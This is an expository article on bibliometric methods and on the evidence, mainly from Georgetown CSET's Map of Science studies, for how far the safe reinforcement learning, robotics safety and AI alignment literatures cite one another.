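# Do Safe Reinforcement Learning, Robotics Safety and AI Alignment Research Cite Each Other? The Bibliometric Evidence

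## The three literatures and how distance between them is measured

Safe reinforcement learning, robotics safety and AI alignment are research literatures about keeping automated systems from doing harm. All three cover machines that choose actions, objectives that are hard to write down, and limits that the machines must respect. Yet people who work near the boundaries between them often describe them as separate communities that mostly read and cite their own work. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and the references between them, can test that description. But its methods measure different things, and a careless comparison can make the fields look more or less separate than they are.

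### Safe reinforcement learning, robotics safety and alignment

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by rewarding it for good results. Safe reinforcement learning does the same while keeping the agent within stated safety limits during learning or use. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost (for example, from collisions or overheating) below a set limit. A typical question is how a legged robot can learn to walk by trial and error without falling more often than is acceptable. In their survey, Wang, Wang and Cheng distinguish methods that change the learning process, methods that change the learning objective, and offline methods, which learn from previously collected data. They list driving, robot control, industrial processes, power systems and healthcare as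 applications. The reference list of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a fair idea of the usual venues. It includes papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, the *International Journal of Robotics Research* and the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*.

Robotics safety includes two lines of work. One is control-theoretic safety, which develops methods to prove or enforce that a physical system stays inside a set of safe states. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) illustrates its central problem with a car approaching stopped traffic at high speed. If the car accelerates now, it won't crash immediately, but a few moments later no amount of braking will prevent a crash. The problem is to determine from which states, and through which actions, the car can still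 stay safe. One common answer is a safety filter, software that checks each action the driving program proposes and alters any that would lead to a violation later. Where people are involved, control engineers often model the person as an opponent in a game who may do the worst thing possible within stated bounds. This work appears in control and robotics journals and at control and robotics conferences run by the IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

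Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work together, including how robots learn what people want. Its researchers might ask whether a factory worker's trust in a robot arm matches the arm's actual reliability. The field has its own conference, the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, and overlaps with CHI, the larger conference on human factors in computing. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024) report in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* that both conferences have dedicated initiatives on trust.

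Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and much of it concerns advanced systems. A typical problem is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system whose work they are unable to check. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety, the wider field around alignment, to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their account, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) then turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Alignment papers go to the large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS), but much of the writing appears as preprints or as posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, which citation databases mostly miss.

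The boundaries between the three literatures are blurred. *Concrete Problems* lists five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designer did not intend), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. Safe exploration is a routine topic in safe reinforcement learning, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites *Concrete Problems* alongside its robotics surveys. Anyone counting citations between these fields has to decide which field to assign *Concrete Problems* to.

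### The claim of separation

Most statements of the claim concern control theory and alignment. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, reviews the main families of alignment methods and finds that the direct use of formal optimal control theory in them is "often implicit or absent". *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies reachability analysis, a robotics technique for determining which states a system can reach, to the text generation of a large language model. It describes control-theoretic alignment of such models as an emerging line of work and its own method as the first of its kind. From the control side, *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) offers a technical reason for the gap. Control methods need an explicit mathematical description of the system, so engineers can use them to secure some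 AI systems but not AI in general.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) also describes a difference in taste: control researchers expect a contribution to come with a formal certificate of safety or stability, while reinforcement learning researchers prize empirical performance and scale. It describes the two communities moving closer, as control engineers adopt learned components and reinforcement learning researchers take up safety. Bajcsy and Fisac similarly report that control researchers already use reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning to certify systems too complex for their older tools. If that is right, the gap between control and alignment may be wider than the gap between control and machine learning.

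These judgements come from informed people, but they are weak evidence about citation. Several of them propose joining the fields, which looks more valuable the further apart the fields are. They also write mainly about methods. An alignment researcher can cite a control paper as related work without using any control theory, or use an idea from control without citing its source.

No published study appears to have directly counted citations between safe reinforcement learning, control, human-robot interaction and alignment. Some studies have measured neighbouring pairs of fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines how papers on AI ethics and AI safety refer to each other's field, and finds that 75% of the ethics papers never mention safety. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, analyse 106,622 papers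 from thirteen leading conferences, but none is a robotics or control conference, and alignment is not one of their five subfields. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

### What each instrument records

Researchers begin a bibliometric study by choosing seed papers, keywords or venues to define its corpus, the set of papers they will analyse. They then choose what counts as a link.

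The simplest link between two papers is a direct citation, where one lists the other among its references. Citations have a direction, so a study can find that safe reinforcement learning researchers cite alignment more than alignment researchers cite them. To count citations between fields, a researcher must first assign each paper to a field. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) does this with keywords for research on reward models (which score a system's outputs during training) and evaluation metrics (which score them afterwards). It collected about 10,000 citations a year for each field and credited a citation to a field when one of that field's keywords appeared in the cited paper's title or abstract. Almost 40% of the reward-model papers' citations went to other reward-model papers, and few citations crossed between reward models and metrics. This method suits fields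 with distinct vocabularies. Safe reinforcement learning and alignment both use the phrase "safe exploration", so the number of citations counted between them would depend on which field's keyword list included it.

Co-citation links two works that a later paper cites together, while bibliographic coupling links two papers that share a reference. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) credits Small (1973) with introducing co-citation and Kessler (1963) with making coupling popular. Suppose an alignment paper cites *Concrete Problems* and a paper on reward hacking, while a safe reinforcement learning paper cites *Concrete Problems* and a textbook on stability. Coupling links the two citing papers with strength 1 because they share one reference, even though neither cites the other. Co-citation links *Concrete Problems* to the reward-hacking paper and, separately, to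 the textbook, but it does not link the reward-hacking paper to the textbook because no paper has cited both.

In matrix form, let A be a table with one row for each citing paper and one column for each cited work, holding a 1 wherever the paper cites the work and a 0 elsewhere. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) gives the standard result that A multiplied by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) yields the coupling strengths, and that the transpose multiplied by A yields the co-citation counts. For the example:

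| | *Concrete Problems* | Reward-hacking paper | Stability textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment paper | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe reinforcement learning paper | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, the coupling strength. Doing the same with the second and third columns gives 0, which means there is no co-citation link.

The two measures also change differently over time. *Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016) points out that a coupling link is fixed once both papers are out, whereas a co-citation link can strengthen or weaken as later authors change what they cite. Co-citation therefore favours older works, and Xie and Waltman (2023), in *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping*, note that it leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet. *Multiplex coupling* follows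 Persson's 1994 distinction between a field's intellectual base, formed by the co-cited works, and its research fronts, formed by the coupled papers. Two fields could share a base in the reinforcement learning classics but have research fronts with little in common.

Bibliometricians do not agree on a best measure. *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy* (2015) finds direct citation the most accurate for mapping literature over a long period. The same researchers had earlier found bibliographic coupling far more accurate over a recent five-year window, and they suspect that the difference in period explains the conflicting results. *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications* (2024) instead tested how well each measure recovered the papers included in systematic reviews. Co-citation outperformed direct citation and bibliographic coupling,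 and a combination of all three did better still. The choice of measure and period could easily change the results for fields that have grown recently, as much of alignment has.

Co-authorship links people who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller prefer it to citation because it records active collaboration, while citations are noisy and run in one direction. But they concede that it misses intellectual influence, since a researcher can read another community's work for years without writing with any of its members. Co-authorship does reveal bridge authors, who connect two communities by publishing in both.

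A topic model groups texts by the words they share, or by the similarity of their numerical representations, and ignores references. The most widely used version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, and the researcher chooses the number of topics. Maps of terms that occur together work similarly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) draws such a map of peer-reviewed AI safety papers, in which safe reinforcement learning forms its own cluster. *Human-Centered AI and Autonomy in Robotics* (2025) draws a keyword map from the robotics side, in which "reinforcement learning" is among the terms with the greatest impact. Neither map can show whether robotics and AI safety authors cite each other.

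### Near by one measure and far by another

Xie and Waltman tested how well groupings of papers by words match groupings by citations. They sorted 433,642 publications on cardiovascular research into 40 topics by their words and compared the topics with 142 clusters that an algorithm had built from direct citations. The match was poor. A topic and a cluster shared more than a third of either one's documents in only a few exceptional cases. If the two methods disagree that much about one well-defined medical field, there is little reason to expect them to agree about fields with contested borders.

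Distance measured by vocabulary can be smaller or larger than distance measured by citations or ideas. Safe reinforcement learning and alignment share the words "reward", "policy" and "safety", so a topic model may place them side by side even if their authors never cite one another. Two fields can also express similar ideas in different words. For example, Bajcsy and Fisac write a person's values into the AI system's objective and a person's critical needs into its constraints. This puts much of what alignment researchers call values and much of what control engineers call safety into one mathematical problem, but a topic model would detect two separate vocabularies.

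Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026), in *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, document a case of this in biology. Agent-based models simulate many individuals that follow rules, and the mathematics is largely the same whether the individuals are wolves, patients or tumour cells. Ecologists mostly call them "individual-based models", while cancer researchers and, now, epidemiologists call them "agent-based". The subfields also share few authors. Of 2,195 people with at least two articles across ecology, epidemiology and oncology since 2010, 91% had published in only one of the three. The overlap depends on which categories are counted, though. Only 28% of oncology authors had also published in another subfield, but this rose to 66% when Pugh and colleagues included a residual category of other biology papers.

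### Homophily and the null model

Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. If 80 of 100 citations go to papers in the citing paper's own field, homophily is 80%. That figure means little without a comparison, because papers in a large field would often cite each other even if their references were chosen at random.

The comparison is with a null model, a randomised version of the network used to estimate what chance alone would produce. Pugh and colleagues built theirs by shuffling the subfield labels among articles published in the same year while leaving every citation in place. They did this a thousand times, each time recomputing the share of citations that stayed within each subfield. Shuffling within years matters because authors can cite only existing work, and a subfield that grew late has had less time to collect citations.

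Comparing self-citation rates with chance changes the ranking of the subfields. Ecology articles gave 83% of their citations to ecology, and oncology articles gave 69% to oncology. But ecology is the largest subfield, so under random labels its articles would still cite ecology 58% to 65% of the time, while oncology articles would cite oncology only 2% to 5% of the time. Relative to chance, oncology is by far the more self-contained. Alignment and safe reinforcement learning probably differ in size too, so raw percentages for them would mislead in the same way.

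Roytburg and Miller add another kind of null model, which rewires who is linked to whom but keeps each author's number of links. It tests whether a few very well-connected people could produce the pattern by themselves, whereas shuffling the labels tests whether group membership matters in the existing network.

### The observed-to-expected ratio, worked through

For each pair of fields, the observed-to-expected citation ratio divides the number of citations from one field to the other by the number that would occur if authors cited without regard to field. A ratio of 1 means that citations occur at the rate expected by chance, and a ratio of 0.5 means half that rate.

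The following table of 10,000 references is invented. Each row shows where one field's references go.

| Citing field | To alignment | To safe reinforcement learning | To robotics | References made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3,600 | 240 | 160 | 4,000 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 750 | 1,950 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Robotics | 650 | 810 | 1,540 | 3,000 |
| References received | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

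Alignment papers make 4,000 of the 10,000 references, and safe reinforcement learning papers receive 3,000 of them. If authors ignored field boundaries, the number of references from alignment to safe reinforcement learning would be 4,000 × 3,000 / 10,000 = 1,200. The table has 240, so the ratio is 240 / 1,200 = 0.2. In the reverse direction the expected number is 3,000 × 5,000 / 10,000 = 1,500, the table has 750, and the ratio is 0.5. Both directions fall short of chance, but safe reinforcement learning authors reach towards alignment two and a half times as readily as alignment authors reach back. The same arithmetic gives the other ratios:

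| Citing field | To alignment | To safe reinforcement learning | To robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Robotics | 0.43 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Homophily, the share of citations that stay within a field, is 71% (7,090 of 10,000) across the whole network, compared with 35% if authors ignored field. This single figure doesn't show that robotics authors cite safe reinforcement learning at nearly the rate expected by chance.

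Li and colleagues describe a baseline that cuts every citation in half and rejoins the halves at random, keeping the number of references that each subfield makes and receives. But the formula they print multiplies the two subfields' shares of papers instead. The two versions agree only if papers in every field make and receive equally many references. If the three invented fields had the same number of papers, the printed formula would give an expected count of 1,111 references in every cell, and the ratio from safe reinforcement learning to alignment would be 0.68 instead of 0.5.

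### What growth does to the numbers

These literatures have grown. Benk and colleagues report that a Google Scholar search for "trust in AI" returned 157 results up to 2017 and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023. Growth on that scale changes citation shares even if authors' citing habits stay the same.

Suppose that the alignment literature in the invented table triples while the other two stay the same size, and that every author remains exactly as likely to pick one given paper over another. Safe reinforcement learning authors now have three times as many alignment papers to choose from, so the ratio of their references changes from 750:1,950:300 to 2,250:1,950:300. Scaled back to 3,000 references, that is 1,500, 1,300 and 200. The share going to alignment has doubled from 25% to 50%.

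Alignment authors' references shift from 3,600, 240 and 160 to the proportions 10,800, 240 and 160, so their share to safe reinforcement learning drops from 6% to about 2%. Someone who compared raw shares before and after 2020 would wrongly conclude both that safe reinforcement learning had turned towards alignment and that alignment had turned away from it.

The observed-to-expected ratio does not fully correct this. If the alignment papers also make three times as many references as before, the ratio from robotics to safe reinforcement learning rises from 0.9 to 1.6, even though the robotics papers' references have not changed. The ratio compares the share of robotics references that go to safe reinforcement learning with the average share across all three literatures. Few of the added alignment references go to safe reinforcement learning, so they lower that average.

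The product of the two within-field counts divided by the product of the two cross-field counts stays the same despite the growth. For alignment and safe reinforcement learning, the original table gives (3,600 × 1,950) / (240 × 750) = 39, and the table after the growth also gives 39 because the growth factors cancel. Percentages give the same result, (0.90 × 0.65) / (0.06 × 0.25) = 39, because the size of each field's reference list cancels too. A researcher therefore needs four shares for each period, two for references within a field and two for references between fields, and a single homophily figure for the whole network is not enough.

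## Georgetown's citation maps: reward learning sits among robotics papers

Calculating such shares requires first sorting the papers into fields. One of the largest attempts to sort research by its citations is the Map of Science, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research institute at Georgetown University, built from several merged databases of papers. CSET researchers have searched the map for AI safety research more than once, and where they found it, and where they found none, gives some indication of which literatures alignment's topics belong to. CSET did not build the map to measure the distance between robotics and alignment, and none of the studies described here reports how often the two cite each other.

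### How the map groups papers

CSET uses an algorithm to sort a very large collection of papers into research clusters, which are groups of papers that often cite each other. The algorithm does not start with a list of topics, so people have to infer each cluster's subject from its papers' titles. A paper with no citation links to others in the collection cannot be in a cluster. *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023) reports more than 120,000 clusters with at least 50 papers and some recent publications.

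Early versions of the map drew on Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, arXiv and Papers With Code. These sources cover journals, conferences and preprints, so the map probably misses most forum posts on alignment.

Clusters are also much smaller than fields. When CSET first searched the map for safety research, nearly 2,000 clusters consisted mostly of AI papers. Two papers can therefore fall into different clusters and still belong to the same research community.

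### From a keyword list to eight clusters

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) ran that first search, which covered three kinds of research. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability research tries to help people understand how models work internally. Reward learning covers methods by which a system learns what its objective should be, usually from people, so that a designer doesn't have to write it down.

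Toner and Acharya compiled lists of search phrases from three documents and the papers they cite. The documents were a post by DeepMind's safety researchers, a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy, and a literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. All three describe the problem from alignment's side, and none is a survey of robotics or control. The ten robustness phrases include "adversarial example", "safe exploration", "safety margin", "graceful degradation" and "error correction". The nine reward learning phrases include "inverse reinforcement learning", "imitation learning" and "human feedback", along with "corrigibility", "wireheading" and "specification gaming", which alignment researchers coined. Toner and Acharya left out phrases that are common across machine learning, such as "distributional shift".

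They then kept every cluster in which at least 5% of the papers used one of the phrases and at least 50% were AI papers, which left 42. Next they read 20 to 30 recent titles from each cluster, including the most cited papers and those with the most links to the rest of the cluster. They removed clusters on other topics, such as spelling correction, visual navigation or electronic health records, which left 13. Finally they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers looked relevant. Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers.

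The 5% threshold is deliberately low. A keyword search of an index such as Scopus returns only papers that use the phrase, whereas a cluster also includes papers that discuss the same subject in other words, provided citations link them. This is an advantage when fields may use different vocabularies for similar ideas. The method still depends on the phrases to find the clusters, as Toner and Acharya acknowledge.

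Robustness accounts for 6,154 of the 15,197 papers in the eight clusters, interpretability for 5,004 and reward learning for 4,039. The total is about 0.8% of the 1.9 million papers in clusters made up mostly of AI research.

### Reward learning among the robots

All three reward-learning clusters are about people and robots. Toner and Acharya give different estimates of the share of papers that concern reward learning in their main text and in an appendix, and the two relevance columns below show both.

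| Cluster | What its papers cover | Papers | Relevant, main text | Relevant, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5424 | Robots learning from people and working with them, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% | 68% |
| 24156 | Inverse reinforcement learning, learning from human feedback, learning from demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% | 56% |
| 78510 | People training robots by teaching them and giving feedback | 435 | 62% | 59% |

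In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes behaviour and infers which reward would explain it. A robot that watches someone carry a full cup slowly across a room might infer, without being told, that it should avoid spills. Alignment researchers care about the method because it lets a system learn objectives that people find hard to specify. Roboticists also use it because demonstrating a movement is often easier than programming one.

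The most cited works in these clusters come from robotics and machine learning and are older than most of the alignment literature. A 2009 survey of robot learning from demonstration by Argall and colleagues ranks first, followed by Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper on learning a task through inverse reinforcement learning and Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. Papers in these clusters were already appearing steadily in the early 2010s, when the robustness clusters had almost none. Toner and Acharya suggest that interest in robotics has been steadier, while deep learning boomed suddenly.

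They were also unsure how well reward learning fits under AI safety. They included it because it bears on the problem of specifying a goal that matches what the operator intends. Some of the papers they read seemed to concern that problem, and they knew of individual researchers motivated by it, but much of the work appeared to have other aims, "such as making robots more responsive to individual users". They were least sure about learning from demonstrations, which they counted as reward learning but called a borderline decision, since much of the research on it did not seem to be moving towards richer reward functions. They did not count research on how people react to different kinds of robot, or on the design of robot faces.

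That borderline decision may be related to the two figures for cluster 24156. Toner and Acharya sized their samples for a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so 81% means roughly 71% to 91%, and 56% means roughly 46% to 66%. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A change in what the readers counted as relevant is more plausible, though Toner and Acharya do not comment on the difference. Both figures are above the 40% cut-off, so the cluster would have stayed in with either, but the choice affects the estimated size of the topic. Multiplying each cluster's papers by its estimated share gives about 2,900 reward-learning papers with the main text's figures and about 2,550 with the appendix's.

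A fourth cluster on human-robot interaction reached the shortlist under interpretability. It holds 539 papers, many on designing a robot's movements so that people nearby can tell what it will do next. Toner and Acharya judged only 16% of the papers relevant and dropped the cluster. Even so, the search started entirely from alignment documents, and four of its 13 shortlisted clusters were on human-robot interaction.

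### Where *Concrete Problems* sits

Toner and Acharya also describe cluster 54141, which they found while exploring the map, although it did not meet their criteria. They call this cluster of 1,268 papers a "grab bag". It contains philosophical writing on AI risk and superintelligence, work on the singularity, some technical safety research, and studies of public opinion about AI. They estimate that 41% of the papers are relevant to safety.

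Its most cited work by a wide margin is Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book that forecasts that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence within a few decades. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is second, followed by Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec's book is a weak link to robotics at best, because Toner and Acharya think many papers cite it for the observation that perception and movement are harder for computers than abstract reasoning.

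This is an odd place for a technical agenda that machine-learning researchers wrote for one another. A paper's cluster depends on both the papers it cites and the papers that cite it, and for a heavily cited work the second group is far larger. *Concrete Problems* was probably placed here because general writing on AI risk cited it more densely than any single technical literature did. Its five problems belong to several technical literatures, and citations from research on safe exploration, reward hacking and robustness would each have pulled it towards a different cluster.

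The cluster failed because CSET counted fewer than half of its papers as AI papers. It was the only cluster on the map that grouped alignment's best-known texts together.

### Apart, or under the same roof?

These locations are some evidence that the fields are separate. Alignment's founding texts are in a cluster with work by futurists and philosophers. The papers on how robots learn what people want are outside that cluster, and their most cited works are a robotics survey and two papers on inverse reinforcement learning.

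The placement alone is weak evidence of distance, however, because the map has nearly 2,000 AI clusters and most pairs of AI papers fall into different ones. For example, all three robustness clusters contain work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, but few people would conclude that researchers on adversarial examples form three communities. Measuring the distance would require comparing the number of references between cluster 54141 and the robot clusters with the number expected by chance, and Toner and Acharya publish neither figure. The placement also doesn't rule out heavy citation of *Concrete Problems* by safe reinforcement learning papers.

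The evidence for closeness between alignment and robotics is that reward learning, one of alignment's central topics, belongs to human-robot interaction on this map. That closeness is in subject matter, and the search phrases partly produced it. "Imitation learning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" are common terms in robotics, so searching for them was bound to turn up robotics papers. Terms coined in alignment research, such as "corrigibility" and "wireheading", would have picked out the field's own papers, but they led to no cluster of their own. Toner and Acharya also warn that some reward-learning work with deep reinforcement learning could sit in general deep reinforcement learning clusters, which they did not count. Alignment researchers' work on learning rewards for simulated agents might well be there, in separate clusters from both the robotics papers and Bostrom's work.

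The two readings can both be true. Researchers can work on the same problem as roboticists for reasons that come from outside robotics, and the motives that Toner and Acharya noticed are consistent with this. The map is better evidence that alignment and robotics overlap in topic than of how much the two fields read each other. It also shows the literature before August 2021, when CSET rebuilt the clusters, and research on human feedback for chatbots has grown enormously since then.

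### Why no cluster on safe exploration appeared

"Safe exploration" was on the robustness list, and Toner and Acharya's definition of robustness research, ensuring that systems "stay within safe limits, regardless of the conditions encountered", is close to a definition of safe reinforcement learning. But the three robustness clusters cover adversarial examples, attacks such as data poisoning (corrupting the training data), and the testing and verification of machine-learning systems. The verification cluster, with 781 papers, is the closest of the eight to control theory's emphasis on proofs.

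The selection rules allow several explanations, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose 120 papers in a cluster of 4,000 on deep reinforcement learning use the phrase "safe exploration". That is only 3%, so the cluster drops out under the 5% rule unless other phrases on the list make up the difference. Now suppose safe reinforcement learning has its own cluster of 300 papers. Many of them would use "safe reinforcement learning", "constrained Markov decision process" or "constrained policy optimisation", none of which is on the list. If only 12 of the 300 (4%) use "safe exploration", this cluster drops out too, although it is entirely about the subject.

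A cluster can also pass both numerical rules and still be removed after a person reads the titles of its papers. Toner and Acharya name only a few of the 29 clusters removed at that stage, so readers can't check whether any of them contained safe reinforcement learning. The spelling-correction cluster presumably made the longlist because of the phrase "error correction".

For control theory, the rule that half of a cluster must be AI papers is the more serious obstacle. CSET identifies AI papers with models that learned from arXiv, where authors choose subject tags for their preprints and editors revise them. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the current database, there is one such model for AI, and others for computer vision, language processing, robotics and cybersecurity. Any paper that gets the robotics tag also gets the AI tag automatically. The document describes no equivalent for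 control. (ETO is the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that now maintains the map.)

If the 2022 rule worked similarly, robotics clusters had a large advantage over control clusters. A hypothetical cluster of 600 papers on safety filters might include 240 that combine the filter with a learned controller and count as AI, while the rest deal with ordinary physical systems. That cluster would be 40% AI, so it would be excluded even if every paper in it mentioned a "safety margin". The absence of control theory from the eight clusters is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI safety researchers cite it.

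### Eighteen clusters of trustworthy AI

A year later, Toney and Probasco searched the same map more broadly, for research on trustworthy AI. They used 13 terms from the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including safety, security, robustness, reliability, privacy, fairness and trust. They did not define safety beyond using it as one of these terms. Of the AI papers published from 2010 to 2021, 322,209 (14%) had at least one of the terms in the title or abstract. They then kept the 18 clusters in which at least 25% of the papers contained at least one of the terms.

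One of the 18 clusters is about robots, and Toney and Probasco label it "Robotics Security". Its characteristic phrases concern attacks on the Robot Operating System, a widely used software platform for programming robots, and the security of industrial robots. Its papers are mainly about protecting machines from attackers, which is a computer security problem, whereas control-theoretic safety protects people and equipment from what the machine does. Another cluster covers explainable reinforcement learning, in which agents give human users reasons for their actions. Neither safe reinforcement learning nor human-robot interaction has its own cluster.

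Toner and Acharya matched each of their clusters to the closest one in the map that replaced theirs, so it is possible to look for the same groups of papers among the 18.

| Subject of the 2022 cluster | Closest match in the newer map | Among the 18 of 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 2381 | Yes |
| Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks | 26042 | Yes |
| Testing and verification | 32715 | Yes |
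| Interpretability of machine-learning models | 5109 | Yes |
| Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 15771 | No |
| Robots learning from people and working with them | 1764 | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback | 20613 | No |
| People training robots | 29472 | No |
| AI futures, including *Concrete Problems* | 44272 | No |

All three robustness clusters are there, but none of the three reward-learning clusters are. If the matches held until 2023, fewer than a quarter of the papers in each reward-learning cluster were AI papers that used any of the 13 words in a title or abstract. A quarter is a high threshold, since only 14% of all AI papers use one of the words. Researchers who teach robots from demonstrations may therefore mention safety, trust or reliability about as often as AI researchers in general. The count is consistent with Toner and Acharya's impression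 of these researchers' motives but is only weak evidence for it, and abstracts are an imperfect guide to why research was done.

The absence of the *Concrete Problems* cluster is harder to interpret. Fewer than half of its papers counted as AI in the older map, so the cluster could have reached 25% only if more than half of those AI papers had contained one of the 13 words.

Toney and Probasco's search also helps with the puzzle of safe exploration. Almost any paper on safe reinforcement learning has "safe" or "safety" in its abstract, so a cluster made up mainly of such papers should have passed easily. None did, which suggests that in 2023 these papers were scattered through larger clusters on reinforcement learning, robotics and control, and that the missing search phrases were not the main problem in 2022. The search term itself is slightly uncertain, because Toney and Probasco's main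 text lists "Safe/Safety" but their appendix lists only "Safety", which would miss an abstract that mentions safe exploration without using the word "safety".

AI papers that mention safety are scattered across 9,120 clusters, compared with 958 for those that mention fairness. Toney and Probasco conclude that safety, reliability and robustness are common measures for many kinds of AI systems, while terms such as fairness and privacy mark out narrower areas of research. This makes citations between safety fields harder to count, because much of the relevant work is not in a cluster labelled as safety research.

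Their study comes closest to measuring citations between clusters. An appendix plots the links among the 18 clusters from year to year, drawing a line wherever more than four citations passed between two of them. This fixed threshold favours large clusters, which make and receive more citations, and the plot doesn't compare the links with what chance would produce. The study also lists the ten works that the 18 clusters cite most. Five come from the cluster on adversarial examples, three from the one on explaining machine-learning models and two from the one on federated learning, a method for training a model on data that stays on many separate devices. None comes from the clusters on robot security or explainable reinforcement learning. The ranking uses total citations, so it mostly reflects the size of the large clusters.

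### The Observatory's count of AI safety research

ETO works at the level of individual papers. It defines AI safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems "perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. The definition explicitly includes reward specification, alignment with human values, the monitoring and control of AI systems, and systems that interact effectively with people. By this definition, safe reinforcement learning and a good part of human-robot interaction are AI safety research. Proofs that a machine stays within its limits count only if AI is involved.

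The exclusions affect alignment more. ETO leaves out research agendas and considers papers less likely to qualify if their main contribution is to reframe a problem. A strict reader could reject *Concrete Problems* on these grounds because it sets out research problems for others to solve. ETO therefore includes more robotics research, and less of alignment's agenda-setting work, than most people in alignment would.

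ETO uses a statistical model to apply the definition. ETO's staff read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each paper as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same papers, and their labels matched ETO's 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules, most of them matching words, patterns or publication dates, and trained the model on the labels the rules produced. On papers not used in training, the model flagged 79.8% of those that human readers had marked as safety research, and 73.1% of the papers it flagged were ones they had marked that way.

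ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) found about 30,000 AI safety articles for 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2% of AI research. That is more than double Toner and Acharya's share, as one would expect from a broader definition and a method that picks out papers one by one. The newest edition of this count, in ETO's Research Almanac, covers 2019 to 2024. It attributes 11,829 articles, or 21% of the world's total, to authors at American organisations, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide.

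The model's errors partly offset each other in that total. If 73.1% of the 56,000 flagged articles are correctly flagged, about 41,000 are safety articles, and if those make up 79.8% of all safety articles, the true total is about 51,000. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel for a small topic. Most of ETO's rules match words, so the model could easily miss a paper on barrier functions or reachable sets that never uses the usual vocabulary of AI safety.

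Only the 2024 edition covers topics. ETO searched the map for prominent, fast-growing clusters within AI safety and highlighted data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data). Neither robotics nor safe reinforcement learning is among these highlights, but a steady field such as reward learning in robotics would be unlikely to qualify as fast-growing. The newest tables break the count down by country and organisation. The engineering company Robert Bosch is among the ten companies with the most articles, with 93. Some of these may concern vehicles or industrial machines, but the tables don't identify topics.

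Articles in ETO's database can carry both a robotics tag and an AI safety tag, and the database stores each article's references. Counting the articles with both tags would give a rough size for the overlap, and counting the references between robotics and AI safety articles would give the citation counts that the earlier studies lack. ETO's posts on AI safety report neither number. The public map allows a cruder check, since users can filter for clusters where at least 10% of recent articles are about robotics and at least 10% are about AI safety. However, a cluster with 1,000 recent articles could pass with 100 of each and no article that is both.

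### What the rebuilt map can still show

The current map differs from the one Toner and Acharya used. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* (2025) explains that the old method sometimes grouped articles on wildly different subjects because one happened to cite another. Toner and Acharya shortlisted one such cluster, which mixed interpretability with negotiation, English classes and after-action reviews. Its closest match in the next map is the cluster that Toney and Probasco describe as explainable reinforcement learning, which suggests how much a cluster can change when CSET redraws the boundaries.

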